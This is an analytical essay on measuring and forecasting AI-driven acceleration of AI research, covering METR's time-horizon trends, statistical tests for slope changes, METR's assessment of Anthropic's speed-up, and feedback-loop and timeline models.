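If the doubling time halves on the first day, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in month 35, when the old trend would have put it at only 64 hours. That is five doublings above the forecast, and the formula gives a standard deviation of about one doubling, so under this method the outcome would have had almost no chance of happening. The error margin covers noise around an unchanged trend and error in the estimated slope, so the chance of a new phase has to be added from another source. The 53 histories may well include changes of pace, which the measured errors would then reflect,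 but AI that speeds up AI research has no obvious counterpart among them.

Replacing time with another variable doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. The 2017 follow-up compared forecasts that extend the trend in costs over time with forecasts based on Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. AI forecasts based on computing power or spending could likewise make much the same errors as forecasts based on time, if the variable they use has itself been growing steadily.

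### METR's doubling times

METR's trend has varied with the period and the tasks measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ord gives the exact doubling times as 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon. The study also suggested, based on six data points, that growth might have been faster since 2024.

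In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised set of 228 tasks, up from 170. The table compares the two sets and includes METR's intervals where it gave them. The last column uses the revised doubling time to calculate how long it would take to go from 2 to 2,000 hours.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Time from 2 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
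| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 64 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 43 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 29 months |

METR did not re-test the models from before 2023, so the revised figure for the whole period combines old and new measurements. Neither version gives an interval for the fastest trend. Only 11 of the models in the revised set were the best available when they appeared, and a fit that starts in 2024 leaves out some of those.

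Using data since 2023, the statistical interval for the ten doublings is 35 to 53 months. That range is narrower than the gap between the estimates from fits starting in 2019 and in 2024. The interval can't be used to choose the right starting year, because that depends on whether the older models still belong to the same trend. Someone who believes that a new phase began in 2024 will fit only the data since then, and so get the early date.

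The faster trend also steepened partly because the tasks changed. On the revised tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for newer ones made the slope steeper, although the models themselves were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and considers them an improvement overall.

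A change of pace can become visible well after the date analysts later give for its start. A forecaster in mid-2025 would have seen little sign that progress had sped up in 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a post about when artificial general intelligence might arrive, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run, so 2024 hardly stood out. Five months later, with newer models and different tasks, METR's fit for the period since the start of 2024 was more than twice as steep as the long-run trend.

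Measurement is worst for the longest tasks, where a new phase would appear. The revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering its upper end from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In a comment on Moss's post, a statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

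By February 2026, METR (2026) was describing the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. METR's limit for reliable readings is 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, extends METR's trend to 2,000 hours, although only three of the roughly ten doublings between 2 and 2,000 hours fall within that limit. It follows METR's fitting rule by leaving out models above 16 hours, and it labels the resulting dates an extrapolation. Its error bands cover the choice of models but not the choice of tasks. Leaving out unreliable readings is sensible, but it also removes the models that would most clearly show a recent acceleration.

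METR's update of 20 November 2026 tried to raise the ceiling. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. It puts the earlier chart's pace at a doubling every four months, close to METR's trend since 2023. The seven-month doubling time covers the period since 2019, so two people can both cite "METR's trend" and differ by almost two and a half years on the date of the tenth doubling.

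### Objections to extending the line

Some critics think the chart rests on too few informative tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that 66 of the original 170 tasks were single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less. In *How to game the METR plot*, Shash42 (2025) counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for that year's models, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. A company could get those successes by training on similar cybersecurity and machine learning problems. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the intervals were too wide to separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an obviously better model released 15 months later.

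METR accepts much of this for individual models, but it replies that models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so comparisons between them are a little more precise than the separate intervals suggest. The slope of the long-run trend is also more robust than the individual models' horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

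Over the ten doublings, a 10% error in the 7-month doubling time moves the date by 7 months, about as much as an error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting point, which moves it by about 8. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, raise an objection that matters more for a new phase. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they test METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours,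 although both increases are tenfold.

Nobody knows whether there are similar flat stretches among much longer tasks. The one that Nguyen and Fithian found covers almost four doublings, which take 27 months at the slow rate. If there were another between 100 and 1,500 hours, a model could cross it with a small improvement in ability, and the chart would show a burst of growth without any change in the pace of research. An unusually steep stretch would make progress appear to slow. The shape of the chart beyond today's tasks depends partly on tasks that METR hasn't built yet.

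Their results also partly support METR. When they computed each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled values matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). They don't dispute the exponential growth in the measured data. METR's chart may be a good record of ability on its tasks even where "hours" is a misleading unit, but a threshold such as 2,000 hours makes sense only if the unit keeps its meaning.

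The remaining dispute is about real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do inside the companies that build it, and that the gap is growing. He relies partly on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. That suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours, while METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR first measured in February, is about 12 hours.

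If real work improves at the same rate as METR's tasks, a gap in level only delays the threshold. A factor of four is two doublings, which take 14 months at the slow rate and 7 at the fast one. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels. Naam's stronger claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's extrapolated trend. If so, the delay would get longer every month.

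OpenAI's other figures don't suggest slow progress. In March its agents completed 23% of tasks that take two to four hours, and by October they completed 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. The task length at which they succeed 23% of the time must therefore have more than doubled in seven months, which is faster than METR's long-run trend. But these success rates are estimates, and the kinds of task that staff give to agents may have changed.

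Progress may also differ between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgment. Companies can train models by trial and error on code and mathematics, where a program can tell whether the answer is right. There is no such quick test for choosing a research direction. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If automating AI research depends on such work, the software trend could pass 2,000 hours without a new phase, but if good judgment matters less than running many cheap experiments, a new phase could begin long before that.

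## Had the pace already changed by late 2026, and how could anyone tell?

Even a forecaster who watches the right measure will recognize a new phase only after it has begun. The first model above the old trend could be a fluke or a one-off improvement, so forecasters need to see several more before they can say that the slope has changed.

### How long a change of slope takes to show

Suppose an index of AI ability has been rising by 12 points a year, and the pace doubles to 24. A company finishes a new model every two months, and the scores scatter around the underlying trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. Errors of a few points are realistic. Epoch AI, for example, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

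The new slope is 1 point a month steeper than the old one. An analyst who is sure there was no jump can use each model's height above the old trend, and the standard error of the extra slope is then 3/√Σt², where t is the number of months from the change to each model. An analyst who thinks there may also have been a jump can't use the height, because a jump would explain it. This analyst can use only the slope among the new models, with a standard error of 3/√Σ(t − t̄)², where t̄ is the average t. The last two columns divide the extra slope by its standard error. Statisticians usually want a result of about 2 or more.

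| Months since the change | New models | Expected height of the latest above the old trend | Signal if there was no jump | Signal if there may have been a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 points | 0.7 | none |
| 4 | 2 | 4 points | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 points | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 points | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 points | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 points | 6.4 | 2.8 |

If the analysis allows for a jump, the first convincing result comes at month 10 instead of month 6. Both estimates are optimistic because the calculation assumes the analyst knows the old slope and the date of the change exactly.

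The speed-up of 2024 took longer than that to establish. In March 2025, METR could only suggest that it had happened. Using data through November 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had been rising 90% faster since April 2024, and that METR's time horizon had been growing 40% faster since October 2024. Epoch AI considers the two results consistent, but the dates are six months apart and one increase is more than twice the other. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the data, came out 19 months after the first of these dates.

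### Testing curves on data they have not seen

A curve with more freedom to bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, so a good fit alone doesn't show that progress sped up. Epoch AI's April 2026 study therefore tested how well eight curves predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its prediction error on models from the following six months. It then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the test. It also checked whether leaving out any single observation would change which curve did best.

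A company that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster, because its best score is updated more often. To guard against this, one of the four versions of the data had a value filled in for every day between record-setting models. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

Epoch AI found strong evidence on three measures that progress had sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics tests. A pair of lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, fit best overall, but several other upward-bending curves fit about as well on each measure. The pair of lines settles at a new steady pace, while one of the other curves, a hyperbola, keeps accelerating. The study is therefore much better evidence of a past speedup than of a continuing one.

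The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies had not trained their models for that setting, which could explain the steady pace. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that showed acceleration focus mostly on programming and mathematics, so progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

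Even the cause of the 2024 change is uncertain, because within a few months companies began training models to reason in writing, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and let models use more computing power on each answer. There were no reasoning models in early 2024, so a forecaster then could not have drawn the second line.

### One strong model or a new trend?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raised the same question in spring 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump described in its title might be temporary. Leaked information indicated that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If an unusually large training run caused the jump, progress might slow again with later models, though perhaps to a pace still faster than before. Anthropic might also have tuned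 its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores on those benchmarks.

Todd looked for a change of pace in revenue, which depends less on any one model. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized eightfold rate in early 2026. Growth in the total would have accelerated even if each company had kept growing at its usual rate, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's share was rising. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold every year, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

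An index that tracks the best model from any company can mislead in a similar way. When a company that has been improving faster overtakes the leader, the record scores start to rise faster, even though no company's pace has changed. To find out whether research has sped up, it helps to follow one company's models over time, including unreleased ones.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the work of about two and a half full-time people and drew on about 15 staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to its own list, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR also saw benchmark scores for internal models, records of training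 compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information.

The unreleased models affected the trend most. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. With their scores included, METR estimated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

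METR's overall judgment draws on more than the index. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. At those rates, a year brings between 16 and 36 months of progress at the old pace. The comparison period starts close to Epoch AI's date for the previous speed-up on the ECI, so METR was probably not just finding the 2024 change again.

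METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and it called that figure very uncertain. If that figure is right, a doubled pace would have been only about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI, because AI supplied 0.8 of the extra 1.0.

80,000 Hours reports some of the evidence METR could publish for that share. Several researchers said AI had greatly sped up their own areas, and one described finding promising directions just by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing what worked. Anthropic reports that the portion of its research work Claude did from start to finish, with people supervising, rose from almost none early in 2026 to about a quarter by August. The slope also changed at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours, but the timing is weak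 support because METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

### How solid is the twofold figure?

The philosopher Toby Ord raised the objection that 80,000 Hours found strongest. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump. If we separate that jump from the underlying trend, Anthropic's scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. This is compatible with METR's finding on compute, since compute can grow steadily over several years and still rise in large steps from one model to the next.

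Ord's reading can be roughly checked. At 1.9 times the old pace, 12 months bring about 23 months of progress, and at 1.4 times they bring about 17, so the jump would have to supply the other six. Forecasting AI Futures estimated that Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of progress in two, which is also a jump of about six months. A single jump is therefore large enough to explain the difference between 1.4 and 1.9, but not the rise from the old pace to 1.4 times that pace.

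Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were only the part of METR's analysis that Anthropic had left unredacted, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. His argument is a reason to reject a jump alone, but not Ord's reading, which includes both a jump and a steeper slope.

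The estimate also depends on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices of method, benchmarks and models. 80,000 Hours says that almost every version came out near two, so the lowest figures were probably exceptions. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Ord's figure is the same but comes from a different calculation. One explanation for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced.

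METR says its estimate might be too high if the baseline was unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was really 25% faster than its measured pace before October 2025, the estimated acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.5. The index also covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and its benchmarks are increasingly saturated. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that had passed the tests of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. If that share stayed the same, it would not affect the estimated acceleration, but the index would exaggerate the change if companies were getting better at passing tests faster than at writing usable code.

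The estimate might also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and it thinks AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. In mathematics, for example, growth in scores has not sped up much, but AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

The largest difficulty is that outsiders cannot check most of the argument. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than it should. It also says that the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff disagreed about what it meant.

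METR disclosed other weaknesses. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies later if it criticized redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

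There is good evidence that Anthropic's scores have risen faster since late 2025, because even if the best-argued objection is right, the pace is still 1.4 times the earlier one. It is less certain that the pace doubled, since that depends largely on how much of the gain came from Mythos. The 80% attributed to AI has the least public support.

### Staff estimates of their own productivity

Some much larger numbers came from Anthropic at the same time. They measure different things, and only the last row is about the pace of progress.

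| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 12-fold | Staff members' own estimates of their productivity with the best internal model | Informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, October 2026 |
| 8-fold | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2021–2024 | Anthropic's records for the second quarter of 2026 |
| 3-fold | Median self-reported change in speed from using AI tools | METR's survey, published in May 2026 |
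| 1.4- to 2-fold | Median self-reported change in the value of work from using AI tools | The same survey |
| 1.9-fold | Growth rate of AECI since October 2025 | METR's assessment |

The 12-fold figure was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain in the whole company's pace.

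METR had its own reason to distrust such answers. In its 2025 trial, it randomly chose which tasks experienced software developers could use AI on. The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same proportional error would only reduce the 12-fold figure to eightfold, so the trial alone can't explain away the Slack polls. The trial does show that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, at least when the effect is small.

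In February, METR (2026) described a later trial that pointed to a probable speed-up with newer tools. But the trial's design had become a problem, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do without it. The trial therefore missed the tasks where AI would have helped most, and METR considered its estimate a likely lower bound. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made the bias worse. METR expects it to grow as models improve, so this way of measuring a speed-up would become less reliable as the speed-up gets larger.

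Participants in a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR thinks that changes in speed usually overstate changes in value. Someone who runs ten experiments in the time of one has probably added nine that are less promising than the first. METR also has some doubts about the size of the estimates. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the report's reliance on a staff survey, criticized the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and said it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

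Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain would have to mean. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, writing and thinking. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely for the models of the time. Staff answering a quick poll probably had a less demanding standard in mind, such as how much longer their recent tasks would have taken without AI.

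Code output can be measured without relying on anyone's memory, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, argues that the figure still implies that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, provided that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. For example, if coding has a weight of one-third in a researcher's output and other work two-thirds, eight times as much code doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

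Doubling the pace of progress would probably require a labour uplift well above twofold. Both the polls and the index indicate that AI help has grown quickly, but the index is better evidence about pace because it measures the models the company produced.

### When outsiders found out

METR's assessment appeared 13 months after the date it gives for the change in slope. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because even an analyst with perfect access needs ten months to tell a doubled pace from a jump in the earlier example. The rest of the delay came from what Anthropic released and when.

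In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

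The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates. The difference mattered because Anthropic had promised extra safeguards once AI was doubling the pace of its research. When reasonable estimates range from well below such a threshold to well above it, a company can defend saying either that it has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't.

The published estimates rose over the following weeks. About six weeks before METR's assessment, the technical document released with Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more. The Claude Haiku 5.5 document then put it at about 1.7-fold. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9-fold, because it included the newest unreleased models. Someone with only the public models would have had a lower estimate and a stronger case that Mythos was a one-off.

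Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. If the redacted evidence would speed up rivals, a company has the most reason to keep secret the evidence that would best show a new phase has begun.

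McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its safety policy. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed its own threshold. It based this on the current pace and on what it expected from its next models.

Outsiders have some evidence that doesn't depend on a company's permission. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether AI had sped them up. METR has also studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and sorted the improvements into human and AI contributions. But these public records can't show what a company is achieving with models that only its own staff can use.

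METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project. It could not rule out a much faster pace within six months. In the earlier example, a doubling of pace becomes convincing after six months at the soonest, and only to an analyst who sees every model as it is finished and can rule out a jump.

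## Why do models of AI speeding up AI research give such different dates?

Anthropic's faster pace could level off, fade or keep increasing, depending mainly on how much each better model speeds up work on the next one. Researchers have described that process with equations, most of which are closely related. The resulting dates still differ by years, and sometimes by decades, because nobody has measured the most important inputs well.

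### The feedback loop

A better AI model takes over more research labour, such as writing code and analyzing results. That labour, together with computing power for experiments, produces better algorithms, which let a company reach a given level of ability with less training compute. The company uses these algorithms and its training compute to build a more capable model, which takes over more of the labour.

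Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe this loop with a standard economic model of innovation. The nine economists include Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR. In simplified form, their equation is

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much training compute to reach the same ability. R is research effort, which combines staff, AI labour and experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises, and k is a constant.

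Now suppose that better algorithms raise research effort in proportion to A^φ, even if the company adds no staff or computers. The growth rate of A then varies with A^(λφ − β). If λφ is larger than β, each improvement raises research effort by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress keeps accelerating, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If λφ is smaller than β, progress slows down unless the company adds staff or computers.

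We define the strength of the loop as λφ/β, so the threshold is 1. In the table, we set λ and β to 1 and assume that the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

| Strength of the loop | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

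In the last row, all future doublings together would take 41 months, so that curve is superexponential. The table leaves out growth in staff and computers, but companies keep adding both. If those additions alone would give steady growth, a loop of strength s below 1 eventually multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1 − s), so a strength of 0.5 doubles it. AI could therefore bring about a new phase through a loop too weak to cause runaway growth, even a phase as large as the twofold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic.

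Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the loop's present strength. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes λ/β equal to 1. From Epoch AI's data, they calculate that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The loop then reaches the threshold if each extra ECI point raises research effort by about 15% (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research effort about 15% more productive.

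The actual gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any speed-up from AI. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which gives the loop a strength of just under 0.6.

The conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in effort, λ/β would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9%. But they consider the fourfold gain very likely too high, and labour is only one part of research effort. If it counts for half, the 9% becomes about 4%. On the other hand, the gain per point has probably been rising, so an average over 16 points probably understates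 the current gain. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" in a note on the paper, METR (2026). They say the least certain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How much labour does a doubled pace require?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra takes the doubled pace as given and works backwards to find how much AI must be helping the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic.

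Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, its pace has to more than double for total progress to double. If algorithms normally supply a share w of progress, their pace has to rise by a factor of 1 + 1/w, which is 2.5 if w is two-thirds and 3 if w is half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

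Better algorithms in turn require labour and experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a common formula in economics, the pace of algorithmic progress is

labour^α × experiment compute^(1 − α)

If compute keeps to its old trend, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of *a* takes a^(1/α) times the labour. When labour and compute matter equally, α is 0.5, so the labour must grow by the square of the speed-up. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times then takes 4 to 9 times the labour, which is Cotra's range. The table shows how the labour needed changes with α.

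| Weight of labour (α) | Algorithms 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had used the same method in the spring. With a labour weight of 0.55 and algorithms supplying two-thirds of progress, he found that doubling the pace would take an uplift of 5.3. He also considers weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which give 21 and 3.7 in the middle column. He says the AI Futures Project's model would give about 8. Anthropic had written that doubling its pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, or about 40 if the fourfold staff estimate was right. Greenblatt was very skeptical of that figure. In the table, only the lowest labour weight with the largest speed-up in algorithms comes close to it.

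Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows only at its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. She therefore estimates that the labour uplift needed by late 2026 is perhaps 10, and stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

Under the growth equation, this requirement can rise quickly. Suppose algorithms used to improve threefold a year and λ and β are both 1. After six months at twice the old pace, algorithms are 1.7 times further ahead than they would have been. Maintaining the doubled pace then takes 1.7 times the research effort. With α at 0.5, that means three times the labour, so the requirement grows from 4 to 12. If algorithms improve at 2.5 times the old pace instead, it grows from about 6 to 32. Cotra's 10 is near the lower end of what these assumptions give,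 unless most of AI's contribution is very recent.

As with the earlier fourfold claim, an uplift of 10 means that staff do everything ten times as fast. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less than this, because they would have to coordinate and many tasks can't be split up.

Cotra notes that her result is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in polls. The match adds little support, since METR treats those polls as very weak evidence and a different weight for labour could have changed her result to 4 or 30. She also argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the strength of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues had put that strength below the threshold two months earlier, before METR published its assessment.

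### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project forecast dates using a much more detailed model of the loop, with 33 parameters and two stages. Before the Automated Coder arrives, AI speeds up research by automating coding. Later, AI systems speed it up further as they get better at choosing what to try, a skill called research taste.

The original version of the model used METR's time horizon to decide how capable an Automated Coder had to be. One parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

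A small change in such a parameter matters because it applies again at every doubling. If the first doubling takes 7 months, ten doublings take 46 months in total when each is 10% shorter than the last, and 112 months when each is 10% longer. We can't tell from METR's data which path is right, as Moss's curves showed.

By August, the AI Futures Project agreed that this was a serious weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, kept the time horizon but added two other ways to anchor the model, coding uplift and revenue. They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. To explain the idea, they give a version with only three parameters. It assumes that the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals:

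months until the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one of his inputs at a time.

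| Inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift is now 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | May 2029 |

The alternative inputs all come from evidence that Lifland and colleagues considered. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean the gain doubled every two months. Correcting for the unusually strong Mythos Preview gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The required uplift of 32 is the full model's median. The present uplift of 1.2 is the upper estimate from METR's trial with software developers, an estimate METR thought was probably too low.

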